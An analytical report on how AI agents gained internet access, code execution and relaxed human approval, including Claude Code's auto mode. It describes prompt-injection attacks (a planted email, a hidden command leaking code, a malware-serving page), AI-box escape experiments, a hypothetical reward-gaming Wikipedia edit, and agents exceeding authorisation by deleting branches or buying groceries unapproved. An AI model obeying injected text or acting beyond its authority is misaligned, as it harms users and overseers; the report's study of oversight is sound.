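# Have norms on AI autonomy drifted? Internet access, code execution, broad permissions and human approval

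## What would count as drifting norms, and what as justified learning?

Norms on AI autonomy are people's standards for how much an AI system may do without someone's approval. These norms mattered less for chat assistants that only returned text, because nothing happened until a person acted on the answer. Developers now also sell AI agents, which are AI models with tools for actions such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages. Many users let these agents work for long stretches without approving each step, and observers disagree about how that came to seem normal. Some think tolerance for risk crept upward in small steps that nobody justified, while others think people tried the agents, saw how they behaved and adjusted sensibly.

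Suppose the order form on a small online shop stops working. If the owner uses an assistant that only answers in text, she pastes in the error message, reads the suggested repair and decides whether to type it in. If she uses an agent, she can write "fix the order form" and go to lunch. While she is away, the agent opens the shop's files, edits several, runs commands to check the result and searches the web for an error message. Each of these actions is a tool call, the unit for much of the analysis in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models.

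A bad answer from the assistant does no harm until the owner follows it, but a bad tool call may already have deleted a file. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Separating Capability from Permission*, which sets out a governance scheme for their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil. They write that once agents execute tasks themselves, "failures become actions rather than advice".

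Two safeguards can limit the damage while the owner is out. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems, so the agent might damage a copy of the shop's code but not the customer database. A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve one action before the agent carries it out, so the agent waits if the owner is away. Permission prompts are one form of human sign-off, which covers any step at which a person must approve an agent's plan, action or finished work. The owner could instead approve a plan before leaving, or read the changes before they go live. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cautions that having an overseer does not by itself make oversight reliable.

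The web search brings a different danger, prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, file or message and meant to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likens it to phishing, with the model as the target. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported. The attack was an email that looked like routine correspondence about a restructuring but contained instructions to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, it worked half the time when the user had asked for research on the day's emails. Such an attack needs both a way to put text in front of the model and an action that an attacker could misuse, such as sending data out. An assistant that can only read and write text mostly lacks such actions.

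### Capability, authority and autonomy

Arguments about agents often confuse three properties. Capability is what a model can do. Authority is which files, accounts, networks and sums of money it is allowed to use. Autonomy is how much it does without a person's involvement. A customer-service worker who may refund up to a fixed amount without calling a manager has high autonomy and narrow authority, and the limit doesn't depend on how capable the worker is. OpenAI uses a very similar example to argue for limits that hold even when someone has fooled the agent.

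*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. It compares an agent that has only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day with one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback. The calculator agent is more autonomous, though it can do far less to the world. (The paper discusses tool access under "agency", which overlaps with what this report calls authority.) It grades autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level, observer, who can only switch the agent off.

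Commercial products already separate some of these controls. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for the coding agent Codex, describes one setting for technical boundaries and another for when the agent must ask for approval. The boundaries range from read-only file access, through editing within one workspace, to unrestricted access. The approval setting ranges from asking before any command outside a trusted set to never asking. A user can turn off the approval prompts and keep the technical boundaries, or keep both. OpenAI uses "full access" to mean removing both, which is a much larger step than removing either alone.

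People don't have to give an AI system more autonomy just because it is more capable. Zheng and colleagues describe two ExxonMobil systems that run with less autonomy than they could technically handle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could complete a repair by itself, but a person approves the consequential steps because an unchecked repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other reads oil field reports, of which engineers have about 20,000 a year to review. It only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well. The company chose these levels of autonomy, though whether it chose the right ones is open to argument.

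Model improvements cannot fully explain looser permissions. They may be part of the explanation if better models make fewer mistakes, but they may also be a reason for tighter permissions, because a more capable agent can do more damage with the same access. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adds that higher autonomy always means less frequent or weaker outside direction. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, but a score for the difficulty of the tasks a model can finish is little evidence of how long people leave it alone.

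Requiring approval doesn't always add much safety either. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that can earn money entirely by itself and another that fails unless its user clicks a simple approval. The two would score very differently on a test of unaided success, but in practice their risks are similar if the user will click anyway.

### What people say, what they do and what the rules state

"Norm" is also ambiguous. It can mean what people say is acceptable, what they do, or what a law or company policy states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023) warns against identifying norms with either observed behaviour or beliefs about what one ought to do. Behaviour and beliefs often differ. In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere reported widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States alongside tolerant behaviour in the encounters he witnessed.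 People can also misjudge what their peers accept. In a later study, every landlord interviewed said that he or she would rent to an unmarried couple, but guessed that only half of other landlords would.

Written rules can change separately from attitudes and behavior. A legislature can change a speed limit on a chosen date, but there is no comparably simple way to change what drivers think of speeding or how fast they drive. Rules, attitudes and behavior can also diverge for AI agents. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to intervene and override. That text can stay unchanged while users approve prompt after prompt without paying close attention, as Mitchell and colleagues describe.

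Users' behaviour can also change before the official default does. When Anthropic published its study in February 2026, its coding agent Claude Code required users to approve each action unless they changed the default, and many experienced users had changed it. Later that year, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the company made auto mode the usual starting point for interactive sessions. In this mode, an automated classifier decides in the user's place whether an action may go ahead. We can't tell from either fact what users think is acceptable, because some will have weighed the matter and others will have accepted whatever the software offered. Anyone who claims that "the norm has loosened" therefore needs to specify which norm, and when.

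### Two explanations for the same curve

Norm drift here means that people loosen their standards for safe practice in a way that new evidence of safety doesn't explain. Justified updating means that they loosen those standards in proportion to relevant new evidence that the practice is safe. Both definitions depend on why people became more tolerant, and neither establishes whether the practice is safe. A practice people drifted into can be harmless, and accidents can still happen when people have weighed the evidence properly.

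People write their first rules for a new technology before they know how it will work in practice, so it is reasonable for those rules to be strict. If years of use show fewer errors than people feared, or if sandboxes and monitoring improve, relaxing the rules is justified learning, and never relaxing them wastes effort and ignores evidence the rule-makers wanted. Norms may instead be drifting if people relax the rules because approval prompts are tedious and competitors are releasing products. Each relaxation is small and looks modest compared with the one before, and when nothing terrible follows, people treat that as a reason for the next. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan found in her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which she coined the term "normalization of deviance".

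Drifting norms and justified learning look nearly the same from outside. Suppose a hospital sends patients home sooner after surgery each year. It may be doing so because trials showed that early discharge was safe, or because beds were short and last year's patients seemed fine. In both cases, hospital stays get shorter and the staff act in good faith.

It is hard to tell drift from justified learning in Anthropic's own figures. Newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share exceeds 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among newer users to around 9% among more experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and the rise in interruptions counts against experienced users having simply stopped looking.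 But people who approve each action in advance seldom need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise somewhat after the switch however well or badly people were watching. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have been keener on the tool from the start. To distinguish learned trust from habit, we would need to know whether each user's trust matched the agent's error rate, which the approval and interruption figures do not measure.

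Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, face the same difficulty with companies. They argue that AI developers are structurally predisposed to drift towards failure, but concede that the revisions to developers' safety policies are equally consistent with learning. They offer a partial test based on timing, in which revisions should follow new safety information if a company is learning and competitive events if it is normalizing deviance. The test is limited because the release of a stronger model is a competitive event that usually comes with new test results, so both often come in the same week.

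### Four tests

Four questions help show whether evidence led a developer to give an AI more autonomy. They apply to one permission at a time, such as web access or running commands without a prompt, because a developer may have had good evidence for granting one but drifted into granting another.

One test is whether anyone set the criterion before the norm was relaxed. If a parent says beforehand that a child may cycle to school alone after ten rides without a mistake, the child could fail that test, whereas a parent who gives in first and then remembers how sensible the child has been could have justified almost any decision. Drug regulators face the same temptation to justify decisions afterwards with non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a margin fixed beforehand. But a criterion set in advance can still be too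 soft. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* notes that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials.

One test of justified learning is whether the evidence comes from the conditions newly allowed. If a user approved every command, an agent's clean record reflects the agent and the user together, and is weak evidence of how the agent would perform without that approval. Feng and colleagues apply this idea in their proposal for "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy for an agent. A new tool or working environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. Nobody can collect evidence from conditions that nobody permits, so the usual solution is a small trial in a sandbox. The question then is how closely the sandbox resembles the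 real setting.

*Did the comparator stay fixed?* The comparator is the alternative against which people judge whether a practice is safe. If each new practice is compared only with the one before it, small losses can add up unnoticed. Medical statisticians call this "biocreep". Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe a slightly inferior treatment becoming the standard for the next round of trials. Suppose drug A cures 90 patients in 100 and each successor may cure up to 4 fewer than the drug before it. If B cures 86, C cures 82 and D cures 78, every drug passes its trial, but D cures 12 fewer patients than A. In general, *k* steps with a permitted loss of *m* allow a total loss of *k* × *m*, which no single trial will reveal. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* proposes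 keeping one high-quality comparator throughout. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing the permitted loss at least partly on the older drug's original results against placebo.

An automated check on an agent can be compared with a careful human reviewer or an inattentive one, and the choice is awkward because it can change the result. The check may do better than a person who clicks "yes" to everything but worse than one who reads each command. Replacing the careful reviewer with the inattentive one in the comparison is not always misleading. If careful reviewers hardly existed, the new comparison is more realistic. But their rarity would mean that the old arrangement was less safe than people had believed, which alone is no evidence that the new one is safe enough.

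*Can bad results lead to a permission being withdrawn?* A restaurant's licence rests on evidence only if the restaurant can lose it by failing an inspection. Zheng and colleagues' design lets an organisation move an agent back from supervised action to advice when conditions change, as well as forward. Barkett and colleagues want enforceable criteria for rolling back a deployment and positive evidence of safety before each advance. They argue that the burden of proof has already shifted if advancing is the default and stopping requires proof of failure. Withdrawal need not be total or permanent. After an accident, a developer responds to the evidence by finding the cause, repairing it and testing the repair under the same conditions, not by pausing for a fortnight and then restoring the old permission with nothing new to show.

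## When were models given the internet, code execution and whole computers?

Many complaints about AI agents assume an older rule that powerful AI should stay off the internet. In an April 2023 essay for *Time*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, listed what he considered the conventional wisdom for powerful AI, including not teaching it to code and not connecting it to the internet. He complained that the industry had broken every rule on the list. If he was right, developers gave up a standard they had once accepted. But the early writers on confinement had superhuman AI in mind, and several doubted that confinement would work at all.

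### The early proposals to confine AI

A common idea around 2000 was to keep an advanced AI in a "box", meaning sealed hardware with one text channel to its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than any person, would talk its way out. In 2002 he tested this on two people who were sure they could refuse to release it. He played the AI in a private chat of at least two hours and promised to pay the other person, the gatekeeper, $10 in the first trial and $20 in the second if he failed. Both gatekeepers let him out. In later trials, run by him and by others, some gatekeepers released the AI and some didn't. The rules kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't check what persuaded anyone, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

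Yudkowsky's write-up opens with a dialogue in which the sceptic of boxing concedes that a box might work for an AI less intelligent than humans. The rules also mention an internet connection that can only send "GET" requests, which browsers use to fetch pages. Yudkowsky thought a real transhuman AI could obviously use even this read-only access to escape, but he was thinking of a mind far beyond any that existed.

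A stricter version from philosophy was the "leakproof singularity", named after the singularity, a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence. Developers would build the AI inside a simulated world, watch how it behaved there in many situations, and only then give it access to ours. But the seal cannot be perfect if the AI is to be useful, because somebody has to observe it, and what they see can affect what they do next. Another known problem was that developers might well ignore such limits if commercial or military rivalry drove the research.

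Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied an Oracle AI, which does nothing except answer questions. They found that even this presented considerable challenges. They were discouraged by most of the control methods they examined, but wanted developers to use the physical ones in every case. The first version of ChatGPT, which only returned text, was an oracle in this narrow sense, though nobody thought it was superintelligent.

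Tegmark's list fairly summarizes what many safety writers would have wanted for a superhuman system. These writers didn't say how capable a model had to be before the rule applied, so developers of weaker models were left to decide for themselves whether to follow it. The rule also had early opponents, who pointed out that a machine confined to a virtual world can't help people with the things they want done.

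### The steps in order

Developers gave models access to the internet, code execution and whole computers in stages over roughly four years. The table lists the main releases, what each developer published at launch, and what critics objected to at the time.

| Release | What the model could reach | Limits at launch | Published reason | Criticism at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (OpenAI, December 2021) | Live web pages, through search and existing links | No forms; a research prototype | More accurate answers, with sources | Rewarding a model for acting online sets a bad precedent |
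| ChatGPT plugins (OpenAI, March 2023) | Web pages, plus outside companies' services | Read-only browsing; a small first group of users | Current information and actions on the user's behalf | Text on a web page could hijack a plugin |
| Code Interpreter (OpenAI, March 2023) | A Python environment and the user's uploaded files | A sandbox with no internet connection | Calculation and data analysis | Tegmark objected to teaching powerful AI to code at all |
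| Auto-GPT (Toran Bruce Richards, March 2023) | The web, files and code on the user's own machine | Approval of each step, which the user could switch off | An experiment in running GPT-4 autonomously | Runs got stuck in loops; one user told it to destroy humanity |
| Computer use (Anthropic, October 2024) | The screen, mouse and keyboard of a computer | Public beta; advice to use an isolated machine | Models can use ordinary software; better to start while risks are low | A web page could get the model to run malware |
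| Operator (OpenAI, January 2025) | A remote browser, including sites where the user had logged in | Confirmation before consequential actions; some tasks refused | Everyday errands online | A columnist reported a grocery order that he had not approved |
| Codex internet access (OpenAI, June 2025) | The internet, from the cloud machine where the agent ran code | Off by default; lists of permitted sites | Installing software and running tests that need outside resources | Hidden instructions could make the agent leak code, as OpenAI itself warned |
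| OpenClaw (Peter Steinberger, popular from January 2026) | The user's files, command line, messages and accounts | Mostly the user's own choice of settings | A personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine | Installations open to strangers; malicious add-ons |

### A browser for GPT-3

The first of these releases included the most explicit discussion of whether web access was safe. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to look things up on the web. The model received a written description of a web page and had to reply with one of a few commands, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The software ignored any other reply. After collecting quotations, the model wrote an answer that cited them. The team trained it on about 6,000 recordings of people doing the same task and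 about 21,500 judgments of which of two answers was better. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

WebGPT was a prototype with a modest job, but it had live access to the web both during training and in use. The WebGPT paper gave an example of the risk. If the model could fill in forms, it might edit a Wikipedia article and then cite its own edit as a reliable-looking source. No human demonstrator would have shown it this trick, but if the model stumbled on it during reinforcement learning, the reward for a well-sourced answer would make it do so more often.

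The WebGPT paper judged the risk "very low" because the model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, which gave it no direct way to edit Wikipedia. The paper acknowledged, citing a science-fiction novel, that a capable enough system might get around such limits by extending its own privileges, but considered WebGPT far too weak to do so.

The first reason was a little weaker than it sounds. Following a link is only supposed to fetch a page, but on some badly built websites it can log a user out, delete a file or ban someone. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that following links "can have side-effects", and relied on the second reason, that in its experience GPT-3 was nowhere near capable enough to exploit them dangerously. That was plausible for a model that still made basic errors, but it would not hold indefinitely, since OpenAI intended to build better models.

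The WebGPT paper said that as models become more capable, the burden of proving that web access is safe should rise, "even at train time". It suggested tripwire tests, which set traps for misbehaviour so that developers notice it early. OpenAI's announcement likewise said that the risks would grow with capability, and that the company was working on internal safeguards. The Decoder, a technology news site, covered the warning about internet access in its report on WebGPT.

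Nakano and colleagues ended up having the model write up to 64 answers to a question and keeping the one that a second model scored highest, which gave better results than reinforcement learning. Choosing among answers doesn't strengthen a bad habit the way reinforcement learning does, although the second model could still pick an answer with a planted source. So the Wikipedia example applied more to their experiments with reinforcement learning than to the versions they evaluated.

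### Whose norm was it?

VentureBeat's *Language models that can search the web hold promise* mentions two models besides WebGPT that queried the web, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 and Google's LaMDA. Meta had published its work about six months before OpenAI. Its design was more restricted, because one model wrote a search query and the system returned documents, so the model had no links to click. The risk VentureBeat raised was that the live web is less curated than the fixed datasets used for training. That is a concern about models taking in bad information rather than about an AI escaping.

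People who worried about an AI escaping disagreed over WebGPT. Its critics accepted that GPT-3 was harmless online but objected to the direction of the research. They argued that actions on the web often have permanent side effects, that nobody can supervise everything a model does there, and that training a model there rewards it for taking the initiative. They also expected other companies to copy WebGPT. One critic thought this was close to the worst direction AI research could take.

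Its defenders replied that keeping a model off the web adds very little safety. A system clever enough to do serious damage with a browser can probably do damage without one, through the engineers who use it or the company's own computers. They argued that the danger comes mainly from a model's intelligence, so a developer does better with a weaker model that has more access than with a stronger one under tight restrictions. They also thought that researchers would learn a great deal from catching a WebGPT-like model cheating in some harmless way.

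Jacob Hilton, one of the project's leaders, responded to the worry about "unboxing" in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). He argued that models need less access to cause harm as they improve, so only severe restrictions help, and those make research much harder. He also argued that early web access would reveal problems "while the stakes are still low" and give organisations practice in evaluating risk. He considered the counterargument that there may be a period when an AI can do serious damage but can't yet escape a sandbox, and that loose habits formed earlier would be dangerous then. He did not find this persuasive, but said he would like to hear a stronger version.

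His first argument could equally support tighter restrictions on more capable models, as critics said. Whether a restriction is worth its drawbacks depends on how much it improves safety, and neither side had measurements. His second argument is better, but learning while the stakes are low is useful only if somebody later acts on the lessons, including by closing access again. He only partly addressed that condition.

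Hilton did name one "bright line". He thought developers should stop and think before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects. He hoped to see, within a few years, an assistant that would do any reasonable task through text-based interfaces, as long as the task needed no such effects.

The WebGPT paper thanks Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, both well known for their work on AI safety, for suggesting the project. This is further evidence that keeping AI offline was not a settled norm, even among safety researchers. OpenAI did hold weaker standards. In 2021 its researchers wrote that more capable models should face a higher burden of proof, and in 2022 the company argued that models helping with safety research wouldn't need unrestricted internet access. The 2021 standard is a fairer test of OpenAI than Tegmark's, because OpenAI's own staff wrote it down before the products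 arrived.

### From WebGPT to ChatGPT plugins

The standard was soon tested when OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, fifteen months after its own WebGPT and nine days after releasing the much stronger GPT-4. One of the tools was again a text browser that used Bing, and OpenAI named WebGPT in the announcement as part of the work behind it.

Much of the earlier caution carried over. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, which OpenAI said ruled out transactions, where more could go wrong. Code Interpreter, released alongside it, let the model write and run Python programs, so it could analyse a spreadsheet instead of guessing at the answer. The programs ran in a sandbox with no internet connection. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the tool less useful but called it the right trade-off to begin with. OpenAI first released plugins to a small group of users.

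The third-party plugins were a bigger change. They let ChatGPT call services run by other companies, including the grocery service Instacart, the travel site Expedia and Zapier, which connects thousands of office applications. Through Zapier, a model could draft and send an email. The browser was still read-only, but ChatGPT could now act on the world in other ways, so the first reason for thinking WebGPT safe no longer held. OpenAI disclosed in its announcement that its own testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could enable fraudulent emails and prompt injection.

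The second reason had been that the model was too weak to do much harm, but GPT-4 was considerably stronger. OpenAI did have some new evidence from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had run preliminary tests on early versions of GPT-4 and found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources. But the released version was not identical to the ones tested, and a test of self-copying provides little evidence about whether a malicious web page will fool a model connected to somebody's email.

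OpenAI therefore offered more proof in 2023 than in 2021: adversarial testing, an outside evaluation, a sandbox for code and a gradual release. I would expect at least that much from a company following its own rule, but nobody can say whether it was enough, because the WebGPT paper never said how much more proof a more capable model should require. OpenAI also didn't say which test result would have stopped the release. Testing increased with capability, but the standard was still loose enough to fit almost any decision.

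OpenAI did temporarily withdraw one of these permissions. In July 2023 it switched off ChatGPT's browsing feature after users found that it could show the full text of paywalled pages, and it restored the feature in September. The company could evidently withdraw access when it had a reason to, but its reason here was publishers' rights, not concern about what a stronger model might do online.

By that autumn, many outsiders found the change unremarkable. The World Economic Forum's *ChatGPT's web search and the path to AI agents* (2023) said that tools turn language models into "reasoning engines", and that running code is perhaps the most general-purpose tool. It called Code Interpreter the next level of sophistication. Only six months earlier, Tegmark had listed much the same ability as something to avoid, so the two sides may never have shared a norm to abandon.

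### Auto-GPT removes the gap between code and the web

OpenAI had kept its browser and its code sandbox separate. Within days of the plugins announcement, Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT, free software that combined web browsing and code execution. A user gave it a goal in plain language. The program prompted GPT-4 to break the goal into tasks, carried out the first, then sent GPT-4 the result and prompted it for the next step. It could search the web, save files and run code, all on the user's computer.

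By default, the user approved each of Auto-GPT's steps. It also had a "continuous mode" without approvals, which the instructions advised against because the agent might run forever or do things its user would not have authorised. Someone soon used this mode to run "ChaosGPT", an Auto-GPT with the goal of destroying humanity. It searched for information on nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, to no effect. For most users, the problem was that Auto-GPT got stuck in loops and ran up a bill.

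Auto-GPT was fairly safe in practice because it performed poorly, and Nakano and colleagues had called WebGPT low-risk for the same reason. But nobody had to make that case before Auto-GPT's release. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 through a programming interface, so any competent programmer could connect the model to whatever they liked. If a developer kept code execution offline, that decision covered only its own product, not what customers built on the same model. From then on, the norms of a few companies could no longer determine how much access models had.

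### Whole computers

In October 2024, Anthropic released a public beta of "computer use", which was more general than any plugin. A plugin works with one service, whose owner has to prepare it. With computer use, Claude received screenshots and sent back mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, so in principle it could operate any program a person could. But on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, it completed only about 15% of tasks when working from screenshots alone, while people completed more than 70%.

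Anthropic publicly argued that it was better to introduce computer use at that point, and find the problems early, than to add it for the first time to a more dangerous model. The company sorts its models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels, and it judged that the new model still needed only level 2 safeguards. If a future model posed catastrophic risks, computer use could make them worse.

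Anthropic's argument is close to Hilton's from 2022, but it is in tension with the sentence about the burden of proof. Nakano and colleagues wanted more proof before a more capable model got access, whereas Anthropic saw rising capability as a reason to give access sooner. The two views are compatible if a developer reconsiders access for each stronger model. Otherwise, new models keep getting their predecessors' tools because of an argument that was sound when the stakes were low, even after the stakes have risen. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 safeguards as a precaution, mainly because of concerns about biological weapons, and computer use remained available. Keeping it available may well have been reasonable, but the low-stakes argument from October 2024 could no longer justify that decision, so it needed a new one.

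Anthropic was stricter about training. It trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet for safety reasons. This was more cautious than OpenAI had been with WebGPT, and by its own account Anthropic did not cross Hilton's bright line. Anthropic recommended that customers use an isolated virtual machine, a short list of permitted websites and a human check on consequential decisions, but customers could ignore this advice. Within days, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had built a web page that got Claude to download and run malware.

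OpenAI's Operator followed in January 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive plan in the United States. It worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers, where it could book a table, order groceries or fill in a form. The WebGPT paper had used form-filling as its example of danger. WebGPT couldn't edit Wikipedia because its software had no command for typing into a page, but Operator could type into any page, so OpenAI relied on other safeguards. It trained Operator to ask for confirmation before placing an order or sending an email, and to refuse some tasks, such as bank transfers. Users typed their own passwords, and a second model checked for signs of prompt injection.

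These protections help, but they are less dependable than leaving out a command. A model can't submit a form if the software gives it no way to do so, but a model that has to recognise which forms need the user's consent will sometimes get this wrong. Soon after launch, a *Washington Post* columnist asked Operator to look for cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31, including delivery, without asking him. OpenAI said that its safeguards had failed. The company had replaced a crude but dependable limit with one that occasionally failed but allowed far more useful work. Most of its customers would probably have made the same choice.

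### Internet access for Codex, and OpenClaw

OpenAI stopped keeping code execution separate from the web in mid-2025. Its coding agent, Codex, launched in May as a cloud service that worked on a copy of the user's code, with the internet disconnected while it worked. In June, OpenAI let users turn on internet access. Programmers had good reasons to want this, because software often depends on packages that have to be downloaded, and some tests fail without a connection.

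OpenAI left internet access off by default and let users restrict it to chosen sites, or to the read-only requests that ChatGPT's first browser had used. In an example from its documentation, a user asks Codex to fix a problem reported on a public website, but the report contains a hidden command that makes the agent send details of the user's code to a stranger's server. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told users to read about the risks carefully before turning on internet access. In 2023 OpenAI had decided for its customers that running code and using the internet should stay separate, but it now let each customer choose.

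OpenClaw, an AI assistant, let users decide almost everything about what it could access. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it under another name in late 2025, and it became very popular in January 2026. It runs on the user's computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Depending on what the user connects, it can read email, manage a calendar, control a browser and run commands. It also remembers earlier conversations and can start work by itself at set times. The project offered a sandbox, but many people wanted an assistant with access to their real files and accounts, which a sandbox restricts.

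Steinberger warned in his documentation that no setup was perfectly secure. Security researchers soon found installations that strangers could reach over the internet, and add-ons that contained malware. They objected more fundamentally to the combination of permissions, because an agent that reads private messages, takes in text from strangers and can send data out gives an attacker everything needed for a prompt injection. Earlier products had already offered each of these permissions, usually with restrictions set by a company. OpenClaw combined them on personal machines, for anyone willing to follow the installation instructions.

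### Access in late 2026

Commercial AI products now commonly search the web, run code and control a browser. OpenAI had combined these abilities by July 2025 in ChatGPT agent, which works on a virtual computer with a browser and a command line. When an agent runs on a user's own machine, its access depends largely on settings like those in Codex. The user can usually choose these settings, although an employer may set limits.

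Developers still use some technical limits. Many agents start in a sandbox or with restricted network access, and full access usually requires a deliberate choice. But read-only browsing, which was the main protection in 2021 and a fixed rule for ChatGPT's browser in 2023, had become an optional setting in Codex by 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly explained most of their steps, often with frank warnings. Neither said in advance what evidence would justify the next step, and without that, the WebGPT paper's burden of proof could not work as a rule.

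## How far has human approval of each action been given up?

A developer can stop asking people to approve an agent's actions without giving the agent any new access. This is easiest to follow in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because Anthropic documents the product's permission settings in detail and has published figures on how people use them.

### From permission prompts to auto mode

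Claude Code originally asked its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users who tired of this had two alternatives, according to Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They could turn on a sandbox, which was safe but took work to configure and failed when a task needed the network. Or they could start the program with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" option, which turns on bypass mode. In this mode, Claude acts without permission prompts or an automated check in their place. Anthropic considered it unsafe in most situations. In one incident the company logged internally, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code, from a shared server.

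Auto mode was a compromise between the prompts and bypass mode. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews commands, web requests and other potentially harmful actions in the user's place, and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. At first, Anthropic offered it only to Team plan customers, as a research preview in late March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that an administrator had to approve it. Each developer then had to start the program with a special option.

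Over the next four months Anthropic removed most of these steps. In May it extended auto mode to Pro, a plan for individuals. From the first week of June, businesses that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services could opt in (Anthropic, 2026). In July Anthropic removed that opt-in step (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.207*). The same month, it renamed the mode that asks for approval first from "default" to "Manual" (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*).

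The reason for the new name became clear within weeks, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had chosen a starting mode kept it, though the program might ask them once whether to switch. Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through its programming interface or a cloud platform stayed on manual approval so their administrators could review the change. Anthropic planned to switch them to auto mode "in the coming month".

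That took longer than planned. In late September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual as the starting mode for all of these customers. By 24 November, Anthropic had updated the documentation to say that, from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan and through every provider. The switch probably came by early November, because release notes dated 4 November (Anthropic, 2026) already refer to a later version.

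Claude Code sessions still start in Manual in two cases. The first is at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. The second is when a script starts Claude Code and nobody is there to answer a prompt. In these unattended runs, the program refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it beforehand.

Meanwhile auto mode was spreading beyond Claude Code. On 22 October Anthropic added a note to its August announcement, saying the mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it reached them. Anthropic also said in the note that the announcement's data was specifically about Claude Code. It said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, which is a reason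 to expect the mode to work elsewhere. But Anthropic had pointed out in February that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can run it, test it and compare versions before release. People have fewer chances to check the work of an agent that handles their correspondence.

Anthropic also made smaller changes between 30 October and 9 November, some loosening controls and some tightening them. On 4 November it made an automated policy called "Judge risky actions" the default for the built-in tools of new agents that developers set up through its guided process. On 9 November it stopped showing permission prompts for actions taken by "mods", which are add-ons to Claude Code, even if the user had written a rule requiring one. Rules that forbid an action outright still applied. On the tightening side, Anthropic added a setting on 30 October that stops Claude's file-editing tools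 from changing anything outside the project's folders, and another on 6 November that refuses an action whenever the program would otherwise wait for an answer. In some setups where Anthropic's servers cannot check an action, Claude Code now asks the user or refuses, instead of relying on an older check.

Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, complained that hardly anyone had noticed the extension of auto mode to every plan, and that teams might have loosened their safety arrangements without anyone approving the change. This is one blogger's impression, not backed by a survey of users. Claude Code does display a notice the first time it starts a user in auto mode, and an administrator can turn the mode off for a whole organisation. His complaint is stronger for teams than for individuals, because whoever sees the notice may not be responsible for the team's security.

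In auto mode, Claude Code still prompts the user the first time Claude tries to read a file outside the project's folders, and whenever the user's own rules require it. It also returns to ordinary prompts if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. But people who keep the default are no longer expected to see each command before it runs.

### Safer than whom?

Anthropic's case for auto mode changed between March and August, and much of the change was in what it compared auto mode with. In March the company reported that the classifier had missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions that were dangerous and that the user had not authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that whether 17% was acceptable depended on the alternative. It said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people in bypass mode, but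 "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action by hand. The company recommended auto mode to people in bypass mode, and for tasks where careful approval took more effort than the added safety was worth.

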